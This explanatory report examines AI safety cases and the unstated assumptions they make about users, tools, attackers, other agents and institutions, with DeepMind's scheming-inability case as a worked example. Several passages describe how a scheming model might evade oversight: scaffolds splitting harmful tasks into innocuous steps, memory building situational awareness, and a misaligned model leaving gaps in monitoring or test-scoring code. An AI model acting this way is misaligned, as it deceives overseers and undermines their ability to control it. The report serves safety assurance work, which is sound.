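# What AI safety cases assume about the world around the model

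## What a safety case is and what it says about the world

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, because regulators want to approve one before they grant a licence. Since 2024 AI researchers and developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. An AI safety case usually argues that a model will not cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

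Most of the text in such a case describes the model, including how the developer trained it, how it scored on tests and which filters surround it. But the harm a model does also depends on where it is used and who is involved. The "given environment" in the definition covers who uses the model, what software they connect it to, who attacks it, what other AI systems it interacts with and which institutions step in when something goes wrong.

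### The parts of a safety case

The usual wording of the definition comes from the British Ministry of Defence. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), issue 8 of Defence Standard 00-056, calls a safety case a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

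To illustrate the parts of a safety case, suppose an engineer has to show that an autopilot's altitude-hold mode is safe. This mode keeps an aircraft within some band around a chosen height.

- The claim is the sentence she wants a reviewer to accept: in this mode, the autopilot will not push the nose down without a command.
- The evidence is what she can point to, such as flight tests and records of how often the height sensors fail.
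- The argument connects the two. The nose can only drop if the sensors give a false height, the software miscalculates or the controls jam, and she explains why each of these is rare enough.
- The context fixes what the claim is about: this aircraft type, this version of the software, trained pilots in the seats.
- An assumption is something the argument uses and does not prove. Here she assumes that the two height sensors never fail together.
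- A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A maintenance log showing that both sensors iced up in the same cloud would be one.

The log records no fault in the autopilot. The software is as good as it was the day before, but the safety case for it is weaker because the engineer was wrong about sensors and weather.

The Ministry of Defence uses the term "counter-evidence" for findings that could refute a safety claim, and lists changes in the operating environment among their sources. It also requires contractors to include their assumptions and the limits on safe use in the report that summarizes a safety case. Kelly (2011), in a set of lecture slides titled *Safety Cases*, says engineers should also state the assumptions and judgements implicit in the evidence and argue for them.

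*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is by two engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases. It breaks the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, starting with a description of the environment and ending with the safety case. According to the paper, no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure of verification, the step where engineers check that the finished system meets its specification. The failures came from requirements validation, where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, and sometimes from an incorrect description of the environment on which those requirements were based. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

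That claim is sweeping and comes without an accident-by-accident count. It also doesn't fully apply to AI, where verification is weak too because nobody has strong knowledge of how a trained model works inside. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more testing of the model will make up for a thin description of its surroundings.

### Boundaries, and why a general-purpose model lacks a natural one

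The system boundary separates what a safety case treats as the system from what it treats as the environment, and whoever writes the case chooses where to draw it. In a case for an autopilot, an engineer who puts the pilots inside the boundary must give the reviewer evidence about their training. If she leaves them outside, "the pilots will disconnect the autopilot in time" becomes an assumption. A narrow boundary therefore makes the case shorter without making anything safer. Bloomfield and Rushby name a narrow boundary as a cause of failure in complex systems, where the analysis covers the equipment (in AI, the algorithm) but leaves out the people and organisations that deliver the service.

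Engineers keep the environment manageable by limiting the conditions in which a system operates. An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a maker designs a system and a regulator certifies it. For a driverless shuttle, it might be mapped streets in daylight at speeds below 40 kilometres an hour. The safety case does not cover operation outside those conditions, so the shuttle should stop if it leaves them. Nuclear engineers similarly set limits on pressure and temperature and add a protection system to enforce them.

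A general-purpose model has no such domain unless someone defines one. Its developer offers it to the public for open-ended use, and other companies build it into products the developer has never seen. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer then can't properly carry out the first five of their eight steps, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements. The companies building the products would have to do that. They also note that the US aviation regulator certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. By that standard, a model could not be certified on its own.

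In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part. The UK's Military Aviation Authority explains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that this works because commercial flying happens in a "clearly defined, stable and well-understood context". Military flying doesn't, so the Authority wants a single case with a single owner for it. The AI industry also divides the work among several companies, but it lacks the stable context that makes separate safety arguments work.

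Developers could also narrow the scope of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests writing cases for specific applications if a case for general release proves too hard. But it adds that developers have a commercial interest in the widest scope they can defend, and that society also gains from wide use.

### Nimrod, a case that took safety for granted

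*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method spread because regulators could not keep detailed rules up to date with new technology and preferred to make operators explain why their plants were safe. After an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases offshore too.

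The best-known failure of the method is also British. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, wrote in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft carried both labels. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "Tolerable".

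Thirty years of safe flying is real evidence, but it is evidence about the aircraft as it was over those thirty years and the way crews used it. Both had changed. The manufacturer fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, and Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, listed other changes among the causes: heavy use over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, an ageing fleet whose retirement date kept moving back, and cuts at the ministry. (It would be wrong to blame everything on a changed environment. The hot pipe was a design flaw from decades earlier, and a careful case would have caught it regardless.)

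The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew how the aircraft really flew and could have corrected the safety case, but they had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop starting from the conclusion. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### How safety cases reached AI

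Two papers from 2024 shaped the discussion of safety cases for AI. In the earlier one, *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments for a system's safety into four types. They expected developers to move from the first type towards the last as models grow more powerful.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing the harm in any realistic setting. A red team, meaning a group paid to think like attackers, lists ways to cause a catastrophe with the model and designs test tasks that anyone following those plans would have to complete. The developer then trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails.

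A control argument is that measures around the model, such as monitoring, would prevent the catastrophe even if the model were capable of causing it. The safeguards argument is a similar claim about human misuse, that refusals, filters and account checks would prevent it.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause a catastrophe but argues that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people accept the judgment of AI advisors that have proved at least as credible as human experts.

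The inability argument claims that a model can't do the harm anywhere, but its supporting premises still depend on the environment. Clymer and colleagues require that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding dangerous strategies, and they single out scaffolds as the hard part. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task, and no red team will find the best one for every purpose. So the developer also has to argue that better scaffolds will add little, or that somebody will notice when they add a lot, and both claims are predictions about people outside the company.

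Trustworthiness arguments also depend on the world outside the model, because the public may together put far more effort into breaking a model's safety training than its evaluators did.

Clymer and colleagues devote the third of their six steps for building a safety case to the environment. The step is to "justify deployment assumptions", and their examples are that the model's weights are secure from human actors and that companies permitted to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. They also tie each case to a deployment window, after which regulators would have to reassess it.

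Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope includes the case's assumptions, a description of the system and any time limit. Under their scheme, the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, began working on safety cases in 2024 and quoted the Ministry of Defence's definition. It judged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time, so it set out to produce "sketches", which lay out the argument and evidence one would expect for a particular safety method and fill the gaps with guesses. Among developers, Google DeepMind has now published a safety case, Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much of the same purpose, and OpenAI has guidelines on safety cases.

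Some safety engineers are unhappy with AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that these mostly justify a finished model at the moment of release. In older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made at every stage, and that tests before release are only one part of the case for its safety. They grant that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system.

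### Five kinds of assumption about the world

An assumption about the world around a model can concern its users, the tools people connect it to, attackers, other AI agents, or institutions such as the developer's own staff, regulators and hospitals. (An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using software as it goes.)

How visible an assumption is also matters. Some assumptions are stated, so a reviewer can check them. Others are implied, meaning that no sentence in the case states them but at least one makes sense only if they hold. Others are absent, meaning that the conclusion needs them but nothing in the text would lead a reader to them. Implied and absent assumptions are both unstated. Any assumption, stated or not, is load-bearing if its failure would leave the main safety claim without support.

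The example case that Buhl and colleagues sketch combines claims about the model with claims about the world around it. They offer it only as an illustration and don't claim it would be good enough. In the example, anyone with a free online account can use the model. An AI assistant monitors for violations of the usage policy and passes suspected ones to a member of staff. The developer argues from the model's inability to cause harm, and aims to show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million.

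| Kind | What the example needs to be true | How visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | People use the model in the ways the risk report foresaw | Implied |
| Tools | Better scaffolds and prompts add no more than a year's expected progress before someone writes a new case | Stated |
| Attackers | The outside red team searched about as well as real attackers will | Implied |
| Other AI agents | No other model supplies the skill this one lacks | Absent |
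| Institutions | The member of staff reads the warnings in time and has the power to act | Implied |

The assumption in the row on tools is the only one the developer wrote down, and the only one with a planned response: the developer has to prepare a new case once progress uses up the allowance. The target itself rests on at least one more unstated assumption. Whether an outbreak kills 50 people or 5,000 depends partly on how fast doctors and health authorities react, so a target measured in deaths also assumes a certain speed of response.

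### What a reorganized society would change

Assumptions like these describe a society in which people do most of the work and AI helps. In this report, a society is "reorganized around AI" when the following five things are true of it. Each is a matter of degree, and a particular safety case could fail well before the relevant change is complete.

1. People delegate most work to agents. A person sets a goal and the agent picks the steps, so the thing to measure is the share of tasks that people hand over whole. A developer who counts on users to read an answer before anything happens loses that check.
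2. Human review becomes the exception. People look at a sample, or at whatever another model flags. This is partly how things already worked in 2024: when Clymer and colleagues wanted an example of a deployed AI system, they described millions of running copies of GPT-4, with human contractors reviewing the outputs that had raised a flag.
3. Attackers and defenders both use AI. A red team's result then depends on which models the attackers had at the time. The change could help either side, and Buhl and colleagues list the defensive use of AI as something inability arguments don't yet know how to count.
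4. Agents deal mainly with other agents. They buy from them, negotiate with them and take instructions from them, and most of these other agents belong to someone else. Clymer and colleagues do ask developers to study interactions, but between the parts of the developer's own system.
5. Governments and firms rely on models for decisions. That includes the regulators and auditors who review safety cases. If a reviewer leans on a model to judge the case, the approval is partly a deference argument, and probably one that nobody has written down or defended.

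## How to find the assumptions a safety case leaves out

Looking for a safety case's unstated assumptions is a different job from checking its evidence. The reviewer grants that the tests were sound and asks what else has to be true for the claim to follow. The Nimrod's thirty years of flight records, for example, were accurate, but they described an aircraft that had since changed.

Three existing methods supply most of a workable procedure. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, devised a way to analyze hazards by examining how people and machines control one another. Assurance 2.0, by Bloomfield and Rushby, is a method for writing and challenging safety cases.

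### An eight-step procedure

1. Fill in the claim. Write out which model version it covers, which deployment, what counts as harm and until what date. Nobody can test a claim that still has blanks in it.
2. Draw the system boundary. List the parts of the working system (the model, its scaffold, its memory and tools, the monitors, the people who approve things) and mark the parts that the tests covered.
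3. Write down the environment the argument needs. Go through users, tools, attackers, other AI agents and institutions in turn. Note who can give the system instructions, who sees what it does, and who can stop it and how fast.
4. Take each step of the argument and ask which fact about the world could change so that the evidence stays true but the claim becomes false. Write every answer as a plain statement about the world.
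5. Negate each statement. If the main claim still has support, the assumption isn't load-bearing and can go to the bottom of the list.
6. For the load-bearing ones, look for something that could plausibly make them false before the case expires.
7. Rank them by how much rests on them and how likely they are to change. Where two come out level, put the unstated one first, because nobody is watching it.
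8. Give the list to people who did not write the case, and ask them to argue that the system is unsafe.

Step 4 takes the most work. In it, the reviewer keeps the evidence fixed and imagines changes in the world. The engineer with the autopilot, for example, has good records showing that the height sensors almost never ice up, all from flights in a warm region. An airline then moves the aircraft to a northern route. The records are still accurate and the software is the same, but the claim is now false. She had assumed that the aircraft would keep flying in air about as warm as the air in the records, though she probably never thought of this as an assumption.

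A badly designed test is a separate problem, because it makes the evidence itself doubtful and an ordinary review should catch it. The question in step 4 is meant to find cases where an ordinary review would find nothing wrong.

### Where the steps come from

The tests in steps 5 and 6 come from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993). The RAND team was helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future, but the end of the Cold War made any single future hard to believe in. The team therefore started from the Army's existing plan and worked back to the assumptions behind it. *Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" on which a plan depends. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes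 to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it false.

In his later book of the same name, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" and explains the method with a plan for a romantic dinner. The assumption that the guest is available is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable for a first date, but fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. The planner may also assume, without noticing, that the guest likes seafood. If that is wrong, it could ruin the evening, but the planner can avoid this by asking beforehand.

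Dewar describes two other ways in which assumptions go missing, and both apply to safety cases. First, planning itself creates new assumptions. A company that answers a competitor by rebuilding its factories may come to depend on stable interest rates, which didn't matter to it before. Similarly, a developer who adds a monitor to a model comes to depend on somebody reading the warnings. Second, success turns some openly stated assumptions into habits, which eventually nobody in the organisation feels able to question. Haddon-Cave found something close to this among the people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

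Step 3 draws most on Leveson's work. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2014) uses a theory in which accidents can happen without a broken part or a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes her method of hazard analysis, in which engineers draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running up. For an AI deployment, the diagram would show the employee who sets the task, the one who reads the alerts and the one who can cut off access. If no feedback runs from the model's tools to the person reading the alerts, the safety case must be assuming that she doesn't need any.

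In Leveson's approach, accidents happen because assumptions were wrong from the start or became wrong over time (Flight Safety Foundation slides, 2018). She therefore derives warning signs from the assumptions behind a particular system, whereas safety managers had tended to rely on general measures such as the maintenance backlog.

The practice of questioning each argument step comes from Assurance 2.0, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each step needs its own justification for why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. A step without this justification may well rest on an unstated assumption about the world. Reviewers collect defeaters and can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues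 credit the hostile reading in step 8 to Leveson, who suggested that reviewers try to show that a system is not safe.

The evidence that these methods work comes mainly from the people who invented them. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up one or two assumptions that were load-bearing, vulnerable and unstated. In late 2000 he told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The man was surprised and agreed to think about downturns, but the market fell before the company had got very far. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove a planning method, and suggest the weaker test of whether planners find it useful. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) credits her approach with a significant fall in accident rates in aviation and other industries. This evidence is fairly thin, but the procedure takes little effort,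 and a sceptical reader can check each result separately by asking whether the claim needs the assumption.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

An AI model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a May 2025 safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. This is an inability argument, so it leaves open whether the model has bad goals.

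The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. The evidence is its poor performance on proxy tasks, which stand in for real sabotage.

If both branches hold, the conclusion follows, and the model only has to lack one of the two abilities.

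The phrase "top human" comes from a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for. If AI models get oversight at least as good, a model would need to be as stealthy as those most skilled people to evade it. The pass mark for a test of a model therefore depends on a judgement about how well companies supervise their staff.

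That makes the case a good subject for step 4. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same scores every time the tests were repeated, changes in how it is set up or used could make the conclusion false. For example, its users could start approving its code with less care than they give a colleague's, engineers could give it a memory that carries what it learns from one session to the next, or the company could start using it on software that updates billions of phones.

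### What six outside reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. When they report that something is missing, they mean it is missing from what DeepMind published. The company may well have a description of the deployed system or a log of hazards that the reviewers never saw.

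The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, so the review is a friendly test of the method, though its findings about the case don't depend on that.

The reviewers praised the clearly laid out argument, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to open-source the tests. They thought the case was more explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. DeepMind had already raised many of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company.

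The first gaps are in the claim itself, which refers to an "AI model X in deployment Y" in the published diagram without specifying the model or the deployment. DeepMind also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 or more deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind also left the system boundary unclear. The reviewers had to draw their own picture of a working deployment, which had eleven components, including the scaffold, memory, monitors, logs and two human roles. By their reading, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

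The case has no model of the environment. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a research laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The reviewers could not find out which teams would use the model, for what work or under whose supervision. They also could not tell whether DeepMind assumed that events inside the company would have no effects outside it.

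DeepMind's safety case also has no proper validity period. DeepMind extended the conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months but gave no measurable sign that it had expired, and the reviewers ask developers to set such conditions in advance. They were especially worried because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind was trying to build some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

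The reviewers' most damaging finding concerns the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the diagram, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They also offered two counter-examples to the premise.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in Britain alone were estimated at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Each disaster resulted from a single change that people had accepted, made through a channel with privileged access, and neither required stealth.

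Knight Capital is the weaker of the two examples, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both examples were accidents, but they are still relevant to deliberate sabotage, which a defender of the case could say is what DeepMind meant. A change that gets through review by mistake could also get through on purpose, and the saboteur would only have to look careless. A third example, the Société Générale affair, which the reviewers mention in passing, fits better because the trader deliberately hid his positions from his own bank.

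### Ranking what the case depends on

How much the argument depends on oversight varies with the version of the claim. The text of DeepMind's paper is about harm through scheming. For that claim, weak oversight removes only one of the argument's two separate supports, because the model might not need much stealth but would still need situational awareness, which the tests suggest it lacks. The claim in the diagram is wider and covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. Barrett and colleagues understand that DeepMind chose the wider wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The argument for the wider claim depends almost entirely on oversight.

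The software around the model could weaken both supports. The model can learn from a prompt where it is running, and a memory lets it build up that knowledge over many sessions. A scaffold can break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless to a monitor. With this help, a model that failed every test could act in the full system much as if it had passed. The reviewers therefore thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

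| What the argument needs to be true | Kind | How visible | What fails without it | How likely to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software around the model doesn't supply the awareness or stealth it lacks | Tools | Implied | Both supports | Very likely, as engineers add memory and tools |
| Staff check the model's work at least as closely as a colleague's | Users | Stated | The stealth support, or the whole of the wider claim | Likely, as output outgrows the time for review |
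| Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm | Institutions | Stated | The same | Already false at some companies |
| The model can't reach systems where one bad change affects millions | Tools | Absent | The high bar for stealth | Depends on what "internal" means |
| No AI model has weakened the monitors and tests that later models face | Institutions | Absent | Trust in the oversight and in later test results | Low to moderate, and rising |

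The order is a judgement, and another reviewer could defend a different one. Putting numbers on it probably wouldn't help. Two of DeepMind's reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They valued the thinking this required but said the outputs were not directly useful. The team gave its verdicts in words such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers, partly because the inputs were so subjective.

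The estimate in the last row is the reviewers' own. They describe a misaligned model that helps to write monitoring software or the code that scores safety tests, and leaves small gaps for a later model to exploit. A related danger needs no bad intent from any model. Teams start by using AI for documentation and simple tests, it does well, and they give it more freedom and check it less. After enough of this, nobody fully understands the software that the oversight is supposed to cover. The reviewers call such scenarios highly plausible without strong controls. They are also the ordinary course of events in a society that delegates most of its work to agents, so a case like DeepMind's would weaken there even if Google changed nothing about the model. (The reviewers add that many copies of a model might pool their access, a risk that a case about a single model doesn't cover.)

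### Who answers for the environment

A developer could object that most of the environment is not its responsibility, since it doesn't run hospitals or choose its attackers, and that it has to draw the system's boundary somewhere. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that designers usually put the parts they control inside the boundary. If they draw it too small, they never deal with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too large, they end up in "impossible situations", trying to address risks they can do nothing about.

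Engineers usually limit the problem by defining an operational design domain and considering mainly the intended use. But Long doubts that this approach carries over easily to advanced AI, because anyone who tries it runs into unsolved scientific questions.

A developer can list an assumption without taking responsibility for it. Dewar distinguishes three things a planner can do about a shaky assumption. She can watch for signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that the assumption has failed or is about to. She can take shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold, or hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Only shaping requires control over whether the assumption holds. For example, a developer can't stop a rival from releasing a model with some dangerous skill, but it can watch for the release and decide beforehand what it will do.

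A safety case can also state a condition on the environment in one line. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent trained through a debate game is honest enough to be safe. One of its four key claims is that the deployment context tolerates some errors. A hospital or a power company can learn from this claim not to use the agent where one mistake could be fatal.

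The objection hardly applies to DeepMind. Google decides which of its employees use the model, what permissions they give it and who reviews its work, so the company controlled most of the environment that the safety case left out. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight, and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever that oversight is absent.

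However, developers can use conditions to avoid addressing risks. A developer could write that its model is safe provided that users behave sensibly and health services cope, which would be a valid argument but almost useless. Someone has to check that the conditions hold. Airlines do part of this checking for aircraft, but nobody may be responsible for it when the product is a public chatbot. It therefore seems right to count an assumption against the safety case if the argument depends on it, it is likely to change and nobody is monitoring it, even if the developer doesn't control the fact in question. Some developers will find that unfair, but they can still choose a narrower deployment in which somebody does monitor the assumptions.

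The list could also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. A list of assumptions that a reviewer compiles the week before release, when nobody is willing to change anything, would have the same problem.

### Why no list is complete

Even a diligent reviewer will miss something. Dewar writes that a planner "cannot hope to identify all the possible ways" in which a plan could fail. He and his RAND colleagues also warned that organisations that write down their assumptions still leave others unstated.

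A reviewer can't show that a list of assumptions is complete, because she would have to show that no other fact about the world matters to the claim. For that she needs a description of the world, and her description could leave something out just as the safety case did. She can't list everything either, because any claim about the future depends on countless facts too obvious to write down. (One of Dewar's examples is that the sun will rise tomorrow.) She has to decide which facts are trivial, and she may decide wrongly. Each repair to the case also adds new assumptions.

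This is a problem for Assurance 2.0, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can report that they know of no such doubt, but they can't show that none exists. DeepMind's reviewers went back to the notes from their first reading and found a few significant points that nobody had developed during the six weeks of structured review that followed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if the monitoring doesn't work.

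Reviewers can at least estimate how much they have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and one finds 12 load-bearing assumptions while the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of what the first one did, so her 10 are probably about half of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Suppose two reviewers have found 16 assumptions between them, and the overlap between their lists suggests that about four are still missing. This estimate is valid only if the reviewers search independently and every assumption is equally easy to find. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. If both reviewers take it for granted that hospitals will cope, neither will list that assumption, and the estimate will barely account for it. The second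 reviewer should therefore come from a different field. DeepMind's reviewers also recommend that people work alone before they compare notes.

Dewar suggests presenting the list under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". In his experience, some of the most critical assumptions are found when a newcomer reads the list and adds something that had seemed too obvious to mention.

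## Tools and access: when the case says the model cannot do the harm

An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case, because the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals or safeguards. But what a model can do depends partly on the software, money and time people use with it. Every test sets these at some level, and the result only holds while real users stay near that level.

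### The cyber template, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The template, written by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is a proof of concept that a developer would fill in for a particular model. The argument has five steps.

1. The objective is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The authors leave "unacceptable" in words, because nobody could reliably turn test scores into a probability of harm. They then split attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which resemble nothing seen so far.
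2. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with a technical job but no security training looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as water or power supply, and exploits them. The developer has to cover at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that a model that can't help there is unlikely to help with anything harder.
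3. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The developer sets the limit at the score of the next attacker up, an "apprentice" with one to three years of security work.
4. The developer runs the tests and shows that the model stays below the limit. It also has to show that the tests contained no serious errors and that the testers drew out everything the model could do for that kind of attacker.
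5. The conclusion is that the model can't raise the untrained attacker to the apprentice's level. Once the developer has shown the same for the other risk models, it can claim that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

Uplift has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field. A model provides uplift only if it raises an attacker by at least one whole tier.

The second step rests on an analogy with people, who rarely manage the hard version of a job if they can't do the easy one. But AI models have uneven skills, and sometimes they fail at the easy version and manage the hard one. A developer who tests only the easiest risk models is therefore taking more of a chance than the template suggests.

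Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so they promise to monitor how people use the model and what attackers are doing, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this part of the case. Harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If a developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

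### What the template states about tools and money

Goemans and colleagues specify the attacker's resources in some detail and rank attackers in seven tiers. Attackers in the four lowest tiers have budgets of up to $1,000, and the one in the worked example also has several weeks. A moderately resourced state can spend $1 million to $10 million on an operation, and a well-resourced one up to $1 billion over several years. A "realistic setting" for a test includes the scaffolds, extra training, computing budget and internet access that such an attacker would typically have.

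Testers should try as hard as the attacker would. If the attacker is a state, they should give the model tools and a scaffold, train it further on relevant examples, and keep improving the set-up until more work stops helping. They should also watch public leaderboards to see which techniques raise the scores of similar models. To account for expert help, testers can let a person give the model hints or adjust its scaffold, and find the least help it needs.

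The authors concede that this search will miss things. Someone who finds a better scaffold may keep it secret, and a state may have private data on software flaws. They therefore propose a limit low enough that a later improvement in performance doesn't automatically make the model dangerous.

They don't say how large that margin should be or how long it should last. The example case by Buhl and colleagues is better on this point because it allows for one year's expected progress. The template also gives no way to convert between dollars and attempts, although $1,000 buys more computation in some years than in others.

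The plan for revising the case also has a gap. The template uses that plan to support the claim about novel attacks. But if a better scaffold makes an old kind of attack easy, the attack is still conventional, and the conventional part of the argument relies on test results from before release. A careful developer would reopen the case anyway, since the template does provide for revisions when "the context changes", but a hurried one could decide that nothing novel had happened and leave the case as it was.

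The template also measures attackers' skill but not how many attacks they make, which the authors list as a subject for further research. It contains no claim that the tests themselves are safe to run, an omission that mattered in 2026.

### What each developer measures against

Developers apply inability arguments by setting capability thresholds, each of which describes an ability that would call for stronger protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm.

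Many thresholds are based on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, which depends on the tools and skills they are assumed to have already. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the wording of both levels for biology. The Critical level for cyberattacks appears in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

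| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Google, cyber | Anyone attempting high-impact attacks | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody in particular, as the model works alone or from a general goal | None stated |
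| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

A dated baseline shows the total increase in danger since a fixed year. If developers compared each model only with last year's models, ten small increases could each look harmless. Anthropic's February 2026 version of the policy gave no date for novel weapons, so the current wording is an improvement. The choice of year also matters, because OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, whereas comparisons with Anthropic's 2023 baseline don't count whatever help that year's models already gave.

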